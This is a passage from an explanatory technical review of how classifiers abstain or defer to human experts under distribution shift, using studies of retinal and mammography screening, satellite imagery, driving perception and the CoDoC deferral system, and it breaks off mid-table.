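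| Method | US, no referral | US, half referred | India, no referral | India, half referred | India, 70% referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.874 | 0.911 | 0.922 | 0.801 | 0.554 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.914 | 0.953 | 0.940 | 0.874 | 0.653 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.903 | 0.917 | 0.942 | 0.912 | 0.674 |
| Mean-field | 0.833 | 0.855 | 0.914 | 0.938 | 0.930 |
| Mean-field ensemble | 0.854 | 0.863 | 0.932 | 0.949 | 0.942 |
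| Rank-1 ensemble | 0.895 | 0.885 | 0.941 | 0.949 | 0.924 |

Without referral, every method in the table did better on the Indian photographs than on the American ones, so a hospital that checked only the usual AUC would have expected no problems. With referral, most methods got worse on the Indian photographs. The two mean-field versions still benefited from referral, and the rank-1 ensemble did until half the cases had been referred to a specialist. A developer with only American data would have chosen Monte Carlo dropout, which did best on that data but was among the methods that got worse with referral in India.

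The ordinary network's accuracy in India hardly changed as referrals increased, moving from 86% to 88% and then 85%. But its AUC collapsed, which suggests a more dangerous problem that doesn't show up in accuracy. The AUC probably collapsed because most of the photographs the network kept were ones it confidently labelled healthy. If so, they included diseased eyes that it scored almost the same as healthy ones, and it was confidently wrong about those diseased eyes.

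### A more severe disease

In the other shift, the networks were trained only on eyes with at most moderate disease, then tested on 3,524 photographs of severe disease. Referral worked as intended, with accuracy rising steadily as the networks referred more cases. With Monte Carlo dropout, the network made no errors on the remaining cases once it had referred about half to a specialist. The ordinary network had to refer nearly 20 percentage points more to achieve this.

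Severe disease mostly looks like a stronger version of moderate disease, so what the networks had learned in training still applied. But the mean-field method, which had held up best in India, did worse than the ordinary network on severe cases and assigned low uncertainty to many of its errors. A method that handles one kind of shift well may therefore handle another poorly.

### Newer models, similar failures

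Two studies from 2026 tested newer networks, and neither found a method that works everywhere. *Uncertainty-Aware Last-Layer Adaptation of RETFound for Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (Mardhani, 2026) trained only a small final layer on RETFound, a network that had already learned general features from many retinal images. On 366 of the Indian photographs, the best model missed three cases of disease, and referring the most uncertain fifth of the photographs removed all three misses.

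The same model then graded 1,878 images from a different collection without retraining. It missed 616 of about 844 cases of disease, and 519 of those misses remained after it referred the most uncertain fifth of the images. Referring a random fifth would have left about 493, so the uncertainty score was slightly worse than chance. Models trained on the second collection did better, and in one of them referral cut the misses from 129 to 72. The failure comes from one model and one pair of collections, but it is as clear as any in the country shift.

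Jebeli, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, used more than 242,000 retinal photographs covering three diseases to measure what share of cases a network could keep rather than refer while holding its error rate on the kept cases to 5%. With the largest softmax output as the confidence score, one network could keep 43.7% of glaucoma cases but only 4.7% of cases of macular degeneration, a disease of the central retina. Averaging its predictions over 20 altered copies of each photograph raised these shares to 60.8% and 57.3%.

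For diabetic retinopathy, a clinic would have to send at least 94% of patients to a specialist whichever network and method it used, which is hardly better than having no software. The networks were also weaker at recognising this disease, with AUCs of about 0.8, and better referral can't make up for that. By comparison, Band and colleagues' best network reached 0.91 on American photographs and was wrong on under 3% of cases after referring half.

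Jebeli and colleagues also found that disagreement among ensemble members was worse at identifying errors than the plain softmax score in all nine combinations of disease and network. But the members differed only in their final layer, so this is a weak test of ensembles of fully separate networks.

### One threshold, several machines

Breast-screening software often still ranks cases well when the data shift, but its threshold for recalling women no longer fits. Kelly and colleagues ran Google's mammography software at 12 London sites in 2023 without letting it affect anyone's care. They had set its threshold using data from around 2016. In the first two weeks, it would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. The software still ranked cases as well as before, with an AUC of 0.98. After the team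 raised the threshold, its recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

That error was on the cautious side, and the extra recalls quickly revealed it. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) found an error in the dangerous direction in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*. They applied a different commercial product to 22,673 Swiss mammograms from three makes of machine, first with one threshold for all and then with a separate threshold for each make.

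| Machine | Cancers found by radiologists | Missed by software with a shared threshold | Missed with the machine's own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 62 | 2 | 4 |
| GE | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| Philips | 33 | 12 | 8 |

The software gave much lower scores to images from the Philips machine. Images with cancer had a median score of 28 out of 100 on that machine, compared with 75 on the Siemens machine. According to an executive at the software's maker, most of its training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. Setting a separate threshold for Philips images helped only a little because the software was also worse at ranking Philips images with cancer above those without. Blum and colleagues chose the thresholds and tested them on the same images, so results on new patients would probably be somewhat worse. They suggest that clinics may need to stop using such software on some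 machines.

### Where referral worked

Referral worked best in the breast-screening trials, where the fallback was a radiologist who was going to read the mammogram anyway. An unlabelled examination in PRAIM required no extra reading, so the software could leave 40% of cases undecided. In Thailand, refusing a fifth of cases caused harm because each refusal could mean a journey for the patient. The right rate of abstention therefore depends on what happens to the patient next, as Chow's rule implies. The Thai clinics improved their results by making the fallback less burdensome.

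The person who receives the case also has to recognise when the software is right. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* describes an experiment in which 22 NHS readers settled 8,732 disputed cases, using mammograms from women whose later history was known. The readers overruled many of the software's false alarms, which made screening more accurate. But they also overruled some correct warnings about cancers that doctors didn't diagnose until later.

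The successful programmes set their thresholds using data from patients like their own, and people kept reading most or all of the cases. The Spanish procedure saves more work because radiologists don't read the low-risk cases, but they then can't notice new confident errors in them. A programme could still send radiologists a random sample of those cases, much as a lender can approve a few random applicants to learn how they repay. The sample would need to be large, because at PRAIM's rate of 0.17 known cancers per 1,000 normal-tagged examinations, 100,000 examinations would contain about 17 known cancers.

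The share of examinations the software flags is a much faster signal because measuring it doesn't require diagnoses. It exposed the London problem within two weeks. In Switzerland, the shared threshold flagged 5% of images from Philips machines but more than 22% from each of the other machines. Tracking this share wouldn't reveal a shift that changed which women the software flagged but not how many.

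## Laboratory tests of abstention under distribution shift

On a road or in a clinic, many things change at once, so it is hard to tell why abstention stopped working. In a laboratory, researchers can add a measured amount of cloud or blur to images with known labels and record how a model's accuracy and confidence change. In these tests, abstention often gets worse as the shift grows, for reasons that vary. Researchers have also found confidence scores that let fewer errors through, even on some kinds of shifted data.

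### Why confidence can stay high on unfamiliar inputs

*Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows a night-time street scene in which an object detector drew a box almost exactly around a train but labelled it a bus with 0.999 confidence. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that many common network designs lead to near-certainty on inputs that are extreme enough.

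These networks use a unit called a ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. As long as no unit switches between zero and positive, the network only multiplies and adds, so each category's raw score is a linear function of the input. The formula changes when a unit switches, so the network divides the space of possible inputs into a huge but finite number of regions, each with its own linear formula.

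If someone multiplies all the numbers in an input by a growing factor, α, the input eventually crosses its last boundary and stays in one region, because there are only finitely many regions. From then on, each raw score changes at a constant rate as α grows. Unless categories tie for the highest rate, the gap between the top score and every other score grows without limit. Softmax depends only on the differences between raw scores, so the confidence approaches 100%.

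For example, suppose that in the last region the raw scores for two categories are 0.5α + 1 and 0.3α + 2. The scores are equal when α is 5. The first category's confidence is then 73% when α is 10, 95% when it is 20, and 99.99% when it is 50. The network has no training examples near these inputs, and its confidence rises only because the gap between the two scores grows with α.

Temperature scaling, a common way to correct overconfidence, divides every raw score by the same number. If that number is 2, the lines move apart half as fast, but the confidence still approaches 100%. Abstaining below a confidence threshold doesn't help either, because the confidence eventually passes any threshold below 100%.

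Hein and colleagues also analysed radial basis function networks, which do not behave this way. These networks score an input by its closeness to stored training examples. Far from all of those examples, every category's score shrinks towards zero, so the network assigns nearly equal confidence to each category.

The theorem applies only to inputs that can grow without limit. Pixel values are bounded, so it doesn't directly cover images, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge, and it can't by itself explain the mislabelled train. It could matter more for a credit model that uses a ReLU network, because incomes and debts have no natural ceiling. A lender can avoid the problem by capping those figures.

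Hein and colleagues also tried to correct the problem in training by adding images of random noise and penalising the network for preferring any category on them. The network could still be very confident about slightly altered noise, so they searched near each noise image for the version that produced the most confidence and trained the network on that. This lowered confidence on noise and on unrelated collections of images, while accuracy on the original task stayed similar. A pedestrian in fog differs from noise because the network should still lean towards "pedestrian", with a confidence that matches how often it is right in fog.

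### Three ways abstention can fail

In the earlier 1,000-case example, abstaining on 100 cases caught 40 of the model's 60 errors and left a selective risk of 2.2%. Suppose a severe shift raises the number of errors to 200, and the same threshold rejects 150 cases, only 60 of which are errors. The model then answers the other 850 cases and gets 140 of them wrong, so its selective risk is 16.5%.

A shift can raise selective risk by making the model wrong more often, by leaving the threshold in the wrong place, or by damaging the ranking, so that errors score higher than correct answers more often. The table gives invented figures for each problem.

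| | Errors in 1,000 | Cases rejected | Errors rejected | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shift | 60 | 100 | 40 | 2.2% |
| More errors only | 200 | 184 | 133 | 8.2% |
| More errors and a threshold that is too lenient | 200 | 90 | 75 | 13.7% |
| More errors and a worse ranking | 200 | 150 | 60 | 16.5% |

Before the shift, the threshold rejected two thirds of the errors and about 6% of the correct answers. In the "more errors only" case, both rates stay the same, so abstention works as well as before. Selective risk still nearly quadruples because the model makes more errors. Reducing that risk would require a more accurate model or more abstention.

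When the threshold is too lenient, the ranking of cases is intact but confidence has risen for all of them, so too few fall below the threshold. Developers can correct this by setting a new threshold if they have some labelled cases from the new conditions. The mammography software in London mainly had this kind of problem, except that its threshold was too strict.

With a worse ranking, the threshold rejects more of the correct answers than before (11%) but only 30% of the errors. Moving the threshold can't restore the original trade-off, because any threshold that rejects more errors also rejects more correct answers, so the developers need a different confidence score.

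A classifier's ranking of its answers by confidence can become so bad that abstaining more makes the remaining answers less accurate. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) gives the exact condition under which more abstention never lowers accuracy, which is that no band of confidence scores is more accurate than all the answers above it combined. For example, raising the threshold from 80% to 90% discards the answers with confidence between those values, and accuracy falls if the discarded answers were right more often than those above 90%.

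Doku tested this on systems including a film recommender. The number of past ratings worked well as a confidence score when the recommender's main problem was a lack of data, as with new users. When the problem was change over time, this score violated the condition as often as random abstention did, because a user with hundreds of old ratings may have new tastes. Disagreement among several models and information about how recent the ratings were reduced the violations from three to one or two. A lender could make the same mistake by trusting a long repayment history from a period of low interest rates.

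### The distance from a perfect ranking

Rabanser and Papernot compare a selective classifier with the perfect ranking described earlier. If a model is right in 94% of cases, it could use a perfect ranking to answer 94% of cases without a mistake. At a higher coverage c, it would make some errors and its accuracy would be 0.94/c. The selective-classification gap is this ideal accuracy minus the model's actual accuracy at the same coverage.

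Before the shift in the example, the best possible accuracy at 90% coverage is 100% and the model achieves 97.8%, a gap of 2.2 percentage points. After the shift, the model answers 850 cases, but only 800 of its predictions are correct across all cases, including those where it abstains, so the best possible accuracy is 94.1%. It achieves 83.5%, a gap of 10.6 points. Of the 16.5% selective risk (the error rate on answered cases), 5.9 points are unavoidable at that coverage, and the rest is the gap.

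Rabanser and Papernot show that the gap can be no larger than the sum of five terms:

| Term | What it measures | What can reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes noise | Errors that even the best possible rule would make on the accepted cases | Cleaner or repeated labels |
| Approximation error | How far the model falls short of the best possible rule on those cases | A more capable model |
| Ranking error | Accuracy on the best selection of cases at this coverage, minus accuracy on the cases the score selects | A score that reorders cases |
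| Statistical error | Chance variation from testing on a limited number of cases | More test cases |
| Residual slack | Imperfect training and distribution shift | Better training and adaptation to the new data |

Bayes noise comes from aleatoric uncertainty. If 30% of applicants with identical files default, even the best rule will misclassify 30% of them. The statistical error is proportional to √(log(1/δ)/n), where n is the number of test cases and δ is the chance that the bound fails. Quadrupling the number of test cases therefore halves this error.

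For distribution shift, Rabanser and Papernot consider all functions of the same general type as the model and ask how much any one function's average output could differ between the training data and the new data. A larger difference allows a larger gap but doesn't guarantee one. The five terms can add up to more than the actual gap, and they interact, since a more capable model often ranks its answers better too. The bound is therefore more useful as a list of things to check than as a way to measure how much each one contributes to the gap. It also treats all errors as equally serious, unlike the pedestrian example.

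Rescaling confidence can't reduce the ranking error if it keeps the cases in the same order. Temperature scaling preserves the order of the categories within each case, but with three or more categories it can change which of two cases has the higher confidence, so it can sometimes reduce the error.

For example, if one image has raw scores of 2, 1 and −10 and another has 2, 0.2 and 0.2, their softmax confidences are 73% and 75%, so the second ranks higher. If temperature scaling divides every raw score by 2, the confidences become 62% and 55%, and the first ranks higher. In practice this reordering has little effect. On a standard collection of small photographs in 100 categories, Rabanser and Papernot found that temperature scaling improved calibration but left the gap almost unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the gap most, because differences among their predictions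 reordered the cases.

To test shifts, they used CIFAR-10C, a set of small photographs corrupted by computer at five levels of severity. The model's accuracy fell further below the ideal curve as the corruption grew. They found a similar shortfall on Camelyon17, a cancer-detection dataset whose test images come from a different hospital system than its training images. They conclude that abstention no longer isolates the easy cases after such shifts.

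The gap can widen even if the ranking hasn't got worse. In the "more errors only" row of the earlier table, the model separates its errors from its correct answers exactly as well as before, but the gap still grows from 2.2 to about 6 points because the same rate of ranking mistakes now lets through more errors. Researchers need a measure that accounts for the change in accuracy to tell whether the score itself has deteriorated.

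### Satellite images under cloud, noise and blur

Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested abstention on satellite and aerial images. Their paper has the same main title, *Beyond Accuracy*, as the retinal study by Jebeli and colleagues. Lehmann's team compared 16 encoders, programs that turn an image into a list of numbers describing its contents. Eight were trained on satellite or aerial images, seven were trained on everyday photographs, and one used random filters as a baseline. The team left each encoder unchanged and trained only a small final layer to classify the images.

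The researchers used four image collections with 10 to 45 categories each, and corrupted the test images with simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur at five levels of severity. Cloud covered about 20% of the pixels at the mildest level and the whole image at the most severe.

They measured the accuracy gained by abstaining on the least confident 10% of images. On average, this gain fell to zero as severity rose. Abstention made the remaining answers slightly less accurate for the random baseline under cloud and for three of the satellite encoders under sensor noise.

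The drop in this gain overstates the damage to the ranking. The encoders averaged 84% accuracy on clean images, so perfect abstention on 10% of the images would raise their accuracy to 93%. Under the heaviest cloud, they averaged only 15%, and perfect abstention on 10% would raise that to just 17%. A model in that condition would have to abstain on most images, and a test fixed at 10% can't show whether its confidence is good enough for that.

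Lehmann and colleagues' other measure averages over every level of coverage. *ShiftGuard* (2026) explains that researchers calculate the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) by first sorting the answers from most to least confident. They then find the error rate in the first answer, the first two, the first three and so on, and average these rates. If the third of five answers is wrong, the AURC is about 0.16. If only the last is wrong, it is 0.04, the lowest possible with one error. The difference, about 0.12, is the excess AURC, which is also the average selective-classification gap.

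Excess AURC still depends on accuracy, but dividing it by its value for a random ranking largely removes this dependence. The result is 0 for a perfect ranking and 1 for a random one. The last column of the table is a rough calculation from Lehmann and colleagues' averages over all 16 encoders.

| Images | Accuracy | Excess AURC | Share of the random-ranking value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 84% | 0.038 | About 0.3 |
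| Heaviest motion blur | 47% | 0.148 | About 0.4 |
| Medium cloud | 34% | 0.187 | About 0.5 |
| Heaviest cloud | 15% | 0.201 | About 0.7 |

The ranking got much worse but remained better than chance. Lehmann and colleagues' conclusion that abstention "cannot defer around confidently wrong predictions" is fair for a system that rejects a fixed 10% of images. A system that could reject most images would still benefit somewhat from the confidence score if it knew that conditions had changed.

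The confidence values barely reflected that change. On clean images, confidence and accuracy differed by less than 4 percentage points on average. Under medium cloud, the average difference was 40 points for the satellite encoders and 24 for the encoders trained on everyday photographs, almost always because confidence was too high. A confidence threshold set on clean images would therefore reject far too few cloudy ones.

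Temperature scaling didn't help, because the researchers fitted it on 400 clean images from each collection, as a developer without cloudy examples would have to. Under medium cloud, the satellite encoders' average calibration error was 0.400 before scaling and 0.403 after it. Combining five final layers helped somewhat, but for one encoder it made calibration worse under the heaviest cloud. A Gaussian process, which estimates a range of possible scoring rules instead of one, roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud but tripled the calibration error on clean images.

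The satellite encoders may be more overconfident because their features, the numbers that represent an image internally, barely change when the image is corrupted. When cloud or noise appeared, their features changed less than the other encoders' did, yet they lost just as much accuracy. The final layer would then receive numbers much like those for a clear image, so its confidence would fall little. This is only a correlation, and one satellite encoder, Panopticon, had features that changed similarly little but was the least overconfident of all.

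The corruptions were artificial, and the researchers didn't retrain the encoders. A team that adapted a whole network to its own images might get better results. But it could not safely choose the network from tests on clean images, because the encoders' calibration ranking on those images barely predicted their ranking under cloud.

### Better confidence scores

A second program can learn to recognise a classifier's errors. In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) trained BERT, a language model that is small by today's standards, to find answers in passages of text. They tested it on an equal mix of questions from the collection it had trained on and questions from an unfamiliar one. Its softmax confidence was too high on the unfamiliar questions relative to the familiar ones, so wrong answers to unfamiliar questions received higher confidence than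 correct answers to familiar ones.

They then trained a second program, called a calibrator, to predict whether each answer was right. It used only the lengths of the passage and the answer, and the five highest softmax probabilities. They trained it on 1,600 familiar questions and 1,600 from a third collection, separate from both the original one and the unfamiliar one in the test. The table shows the share of questions each method could answer while meeting a required accuracy, averaged over 20 combinations of collections.

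| Confidence score | Answered at 80% accuracy | Answered at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Calibrator trained on familiar questions only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on familiar and other questions | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ranking | 74.9% | 66.6% |

The best calibrator closed almost a third of the gap between softmax and a perfect ranking at 80% accuracy, and less than a fifth at 90%. A developer can't collect examples of every future shift, but these results suggest that examples of a different shift still help. They helped more in training the calibrator than in training the language model itself, which could answer 51.8% of questions at 80% accuracy when Kamath and colleagues added them to its training data.

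Liang and colleagues proposed scores that need no further training. One is the margin, the difference between the two highest raw scores. In the temperature-scaling example, the two images have margins of 1 and 1.8. Dividing every raw score by 2 halves both margins, so the second image still ranks higher. Unlike the margin, softmax confidence can rank cases differently when only the scale of the raw scores changes. The margin doesn't solve Hein's problem, because it also grows without limit far from the training data.

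Liang and colleagues also explain why detecting unfamiliar inputs isn't enough for abstention. An abstention score should identify likely errors, whether or not the input is familiar. Suppose 300 of 1,000 road images contain snow, and a model trained without snow still labels 240 of the 300 correctly. Abstaining on every image flagged by a perfect snow detector would discard those 240 correct answers and miss the errors on the other 700 images.

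*Know When to Abstain* (Heng and Soh, 2025; ICLR 2026) turned this aim into a formula using the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result in statistics. Among all rules that reject the same share of correct answers, the one that accepts the fewest errors ranks cases by a likelihood ratio, which is how common such a case is among the model's correct answers divided by how common it is among its errors. If one kind of image makes up 3% of the correct answers and 1% of the errors, its ratio is 3. If another makes up 2% of the correct answers and 8% of the errors, its ratio is 0.25, and the model should abstain on it first.

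Nobody knows these frequencies exactly, so Heng and Soh estimate them. They divide the labelled training images into those the model gets right and those it gets wrong. For a new image, one version of their score finds the nearest images in each group, typically 25 to 50, and compares the average distances. An image close to past errors gets a low score even if it resembles the training data, whereas an ordinary distance score would rate it as reliable. A second version compares distances to the average image of each category within the two groups, allowing for how spread out the images are.

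They tested these scores on the ImageNet collection and on six shifted versions of it, which include sketches, artistic renditions and corrupted photographs. Their models included CLIP, which matches images with written descriptions, and EVA, an image classifier. They also tested a language model that rates product reviews, using reviews unlike those in its training data. The table gives the AURC on the same scale as before, where 0 is a perfect ranking and 1 is a random one. The likelihood-ratio figures come from the better version for each model.

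| Confidence score | CLIP | EVA | Product reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.387 | 0.264 | 0.401 |
| Margin | 0.200 | 0.172 | 0.410 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.225 | 0.180 | 0.412 |
| Likelihood ratio and margin combined | 0.163 | 0.157 | 0.394 |

On images, the margin removed much of the ranking error without any extra data, and adding the likelihood ratio removed more. On product reviews the gains were tiny, and the best result, 0.387, came from combining the likelihood ratio with softmax. A score that works well on images may therefore not work well on other data.

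Better ranking also doesn't prevent the errors a less accurate model makes. With the combined score, CLIP's ranking was about as good on a mixture of clean and corrupted images (0.175) as on clean images alone (0.187). But its average error rate over all coverage levels (AURC without the adjustment for accuracy) rose from 4.0% to 11.3%. This is close to the "more errors only" case, in which the score still ranks answers well but more of them are wrong.

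In *On selective classification under distribution shift*, Cattelan and Silva reached a similar conclusion from 84 ImageNet classifiers. Many of the classifiers had badly ordered confidence scores even on ordinary images. The researchers corrected this by dividing each image's raw scores by a measure of their overall size and using the largest result as the confidence. Unlike temperature scaling, this divides by a different number for each image, so it can reorder the images by confidence. The gains were similar on shifted images, and the slight decline that remained was no more than the researchers would expect from the classifiers' lower accuracy.

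These results are more encouraging than those from satellite images, partly because the shifts were milder. CLIP and EVA were also trained on very large collections that may have contained similar images, although Heng and Soh's scores also did best with an older network trained only on ImageNet. Their method has a further weakness under shift because it uses training images to estimate where errors are common. If fog or a new camera causes kinds of errors that were rare in training, the training images near the new case may all be ones the model classified correctly.

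### Tests on driving perception

*Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested abstention on whole images. A separate model estimated how unusual each image was, and the system withheld the most unusual ones from a network that labels every pixel of a road scene. The network did better on the remaining images as the filter became stricter. The filter used a large general-purpose vision model, so it didn't depend on the labeling network's confidence. But it still used the same camera image, and a moving car needs a safe fallback when the system withholds an image.

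Abstention can also be too frequent to be practical. *Beyond Confidence* (2025) measured how often a system with two thresholds abstained under simulated bad weather. On ImageNet photographs, it abstained on about half of the images even in mild conditions, and on up to 63% in rain. On lidar-style scans of single objects, the rate rose from about 14% under mild disturbance to 46% in heavy rain. The system did respond to worse conditions, but a car that abstained on half of what it saw would be stopping or slowing most of the time. Neither dataset contains road scenes.

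An object detector drops any box whose confidence is below a threshold, and the car then treats that spot as empty instead of requesting help. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, set a detector's threshold so that it would miss no more than 20% of objects. With a threshold set on clear days, the detector missed 28 to 36% of objects at night.

Setting a new threshold for night images brought the misses back within the limit, but it produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image, so many that a planner could hardly use the output. In a separate collection of fog, rain, snow and sand images, new thresholds for each condition met the limit with only 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. The old threshold was a problem in both collections, but at night the detector also scored many real objects lower than false detections.

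Taylor and colleagues propose that developers directly choose the trade-off between false alarms and missed objects. If a developer would accept λ false alarms to avoid one missed object, the detector should keep every box that has at least a 1/(1 + λ) probability of containing a real object. With λ at 1,000, the cut-off is 1/1,001, the same as in the earlier braking example. The rule requires calibrated probabilities, which the researchers estimate with a second model that uses details of each box. They plan to test it on images not used for fitting.

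Another option is to decide in advance which conditions a detector can handle and keep the car out of the rest. Li and colleagues added simulated fog, rain and darkness to 7,481 labelled road images and checked under which conditions three detectors met a minimum score that penalises both missed vehicles and false alarms. The detector that did best on clear images was the only one to fail in one combination of fog and darkness. When the researchers used one detector's limits to predict another's, 34.5% of the predictions were wrong, compared with about 1% when they used measurements of the same detector.

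They also predicted each detector's limits for new scenes on a route where they had already tested it. Predictions made from one clear image of the new scene were right for 78% of weather settings, and four tests on that scene raised this to 82%. A car that relied on these predictions would not need a confidence score for each object, but in about one setting in five it would either drive when it should not or stay parked when it could have driven.

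## Training a model to defer to experts, and what happens when experts or data change

A confidence threshold sends a case to an expert whenever the model's confidence is low, even if the expert would do no better, as happened with car-loan underwriters on complex loans. In learning to defer, the system hands over a case only if the expert is more likely than the model to be right.

Suppose a model reads chest X-rays and is 60% confident in its answer on each of two images. One is blurred because the patient moved, and a radiologist would have a 55% chance of reading it correctly. The other shows a rare implant that was missing from the model's training data, and a radiologist would have a 95% chance. A rule that refers every image below 80% confidence would send both to the radiologist, while a model trained to defer would refer only the one with the implant. Such a model can also refer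 images that the 80% rule would keep. If the model is 90% likely to be right about a third image and the radiologist is 99% likely, the radiologist should read it unless the extra reading costs too much.

### The loss of the whole system

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, wrote this aim as a single quantity to minimise. On each case the system keeps, it incurs the model's loss. On each case it defers, it incurs the expert's loss plus any cost of consulting the expert. The system loss is the average over all cases:

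L = average of { model's loss, if the system keeps the case; expert's loss + consultation cost, if it defers }

In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, the model made 20 errors on the 900 cases it kept, and reviewers made 15 on the 100 they received. If an error counts as 1 and a review as 0.05, the system loss is (20 + 15 + 5)/1,000, or 0.04. The model alone would have a loss of 0.06.

If the model is right on a given case with probability p, the expert is right with probability q, and consulting the expert carries a penalty c, the system should defer when q − c is at least p. Chow's rule is the special case in which deferring has the same total expected loss every time, so the decision depends only on the model's confidence.

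Estimating q is hard because the expert may have information that the model lacks, such as the patient's history. The system then has to predict when that information will help, without having access to it.

### Why training needs a substitute loss

Developers train a neural network by making many small changes to its internal numbers, each in the direction that lowers the loss. An error count rarely shows which direction to take, because small changes usually don't affect it. For example, raising the correct category's raw score from 1.0 to 1.1 usually leaves both the decision and the count unchanged. Developers therefore minimise a surrogate loss, a substitute that changes smoothly with the scores.

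Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate loss treats "defer" as one more category, so softmax gives it a share alongside the others. The loss on a training example is −log(share of the correct category). If the expert got that example right, the loss also includes −log(share of "defer"). The loss therefore rewards a larger share for the correct category on every example, and a larger share for "defer" only where the expert was right. In use, the system chooses the option with the largest share.

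A surrogate is consistent if minimising it leads to the same decisions as minimising the real loss. The table shows the shares that minimise this surrogate for the two X-rays if a disease is present in 60% of such images.

| | Disease | No disease | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred image (radiologist right 55% of the time) | 38.7% | 25.8% | 35.5% |
| Rare implant (radiologist right 95% of the time) | 30.8% | 20.5% | 48.7% |

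Each share is the true probability divided by one plus the radiologist's accuracy (0.60/1.55 is 38.7%, for example). Dividing everything by the same number keeps the order, so "defer" gets the largest share only when the radiologist is more likely to be right than the model's best guess. Mozannar and Sontag proved that this works for any number of categories.

A consistent method is guaranteed to find the best rule only with unlimited data and a network flexible enough to represent that rule. A simpler method, which is also consistent, is to train the model alone, train a second model to predict when the expert is right, and compare their confidence. But if the model is limited, this method can waste its capacity on cases the expert could handle. In an example from the same paper, the expert is perfect on the larger of two groups of cases, and the model can only separate categories with a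 straight line. If developers train the model alone, the line has to fit both groups and probably suits neither. If they train it together with the deferral rule, the expert can take the larger group and the line can fit the smaller one.

*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) reports that even joint training can go badly when there are several experts. Each expert who gets an example right adds a term to the loss, so an example that nine experts got right has ten times the weight of one that they all got wrong. The extra terms also shrink the share of probability that each category gets. With ten experts who are each right 90% of the time, a category with a true probability of 60% gets a share of only 6%. The categories are still in the correct order, but the network has to learn that order from much smaller differences.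 The paper's alternative gives each expert a separate output, and it beat the older loss in all 36 matched comparisons on a collection of clothing photographs.

### CoDoC: deferral added to existing medical software

Hospitals often can't retrain the diagnostic software they buy, for regulatory or commercial reasons. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens et al., 2022) describes CoDoC, a system that leaves the software unchanged. The researchers, most of them at Google and DeepMind, published a later version of the paper in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. CoDoC uses only the software's confidence score for an image to decide whether to accept the software's answer or send the image to clinicians, who read it as usual, without the software.

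To set the rule, a site needs the software's score, the clinicians' decision, and the true diagnosis from a biopsy or laboratory test for many past patients. CoDoC estimates how well the software and the clinicians do at each score, and defers to the clinicians in the range where they do better. It smooths these estimates because a rule fitted too closely to a few dozen cancers won't work on new cases. Smoothing helped when data were scarce, but made almost no difference when the site had plenty.

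The table gives the share of people with the disease whom each method flagged, then the share of people without the disease whom it cleared.

| Test data | Clinicians | Software | CoDoC |
|---|---|---|---|
| British mammograms, with two readers | 67.6% / 96.1% | 64.9% / 93.9% | 68.3% / 96.9% |
| New York mammograms, with one reader | 96.7% / 84.5% | 86.7% / 70.0% | 96.7% / 90.9% |
| Bangladeshi chest X-rays, tuberculosis software 3 | 89.4% / 62.4% | 89.7% / 62.7% | 89.2% / 67.7% |

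The British test covered 25,856 women, 414 of whom had cancer. With CoDoC, false alarms fell from 39 to 31 per 1,000 women without cancer, and human readings per woman fell from 2.1 to 0.7. The paper's headline figure is a 25% cut in false alarms, but these rates imply a cut of about 20%. The New York result is less certain because the test set had only about 30 cancers, so one more miss would lower the detection rate by more than three percentage points.

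The tuberculosis test is the most informative about when deferral helps. It used records of 23,954 people screened at three centres in Dhaka. Radiologists and five commercial programs had read their X-rays, and all five programs did better overall than the radiologists. CoDoC still improved three of the programs, clearing between 1.7 and 5.0 percentage points more of the people without tuberculosis, with a radiologist reading one in every three or four X-rays. Deferring selected cases to an expert can therefore help even when the expert is less accurate on average than the program.

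CoDoC didn't improve the two best programs. Dvijotham and colleagues tested whether any rule based on the confidence score could have, by letting CoDoC defer in up to ten separate score ranges and fitting those ranges to the test answers. Even with this unfair advantage, CoDoC barely improved on the programs. A hospital can run the same check on its own past cases before it pays anyone to read deferred ones.

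The researchers also tested one of the mammography programs at an American screening centre whose patients were not in its training data. The program did clearly worse there. After the researchers set CoDoC's rule using 8,783 local cases, 139 of them with cancer, CoDoC detected 6.9 percentage points more cancers than the centre's own readers (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 13.2), with 55% fewer readings. They report a benefit from as few as 40 local cases.

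This is a success under distribution shift, but it depended on cases with known diagnoses from the new site. The result doesn't show how the old rule would have performed there. Such diagnoses can take years to collect, as in the British test, which relied on 39 months of follow-up.

### What a shift does to a deferral rule

A deferral rule depends on estimates of the model's accuracy, the expert's accuracy, and which cases each handles better. A change in the data or the expert can make any of these estimates wrong.

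Suppose 800 of 1,000 cases are ordinary and 200 are unusual. The model is right on 96% of the ordinary cases and 70% of the unusual ones, while the expert is right on 92% and 90%. The best rule is for the model to decide the ordinary cases and defer the unusual ones to the expert, which produces 52 errors. The table shows what happens if conditions change but the rule stays the same.

| Change | Errors with the old rule | Errors with the best possible rule |
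|---|---|---|
| None | 52 | 52 |
| A new scanner cuts the model's accuracy on ordinary cases to 85% | 140 | 84 |
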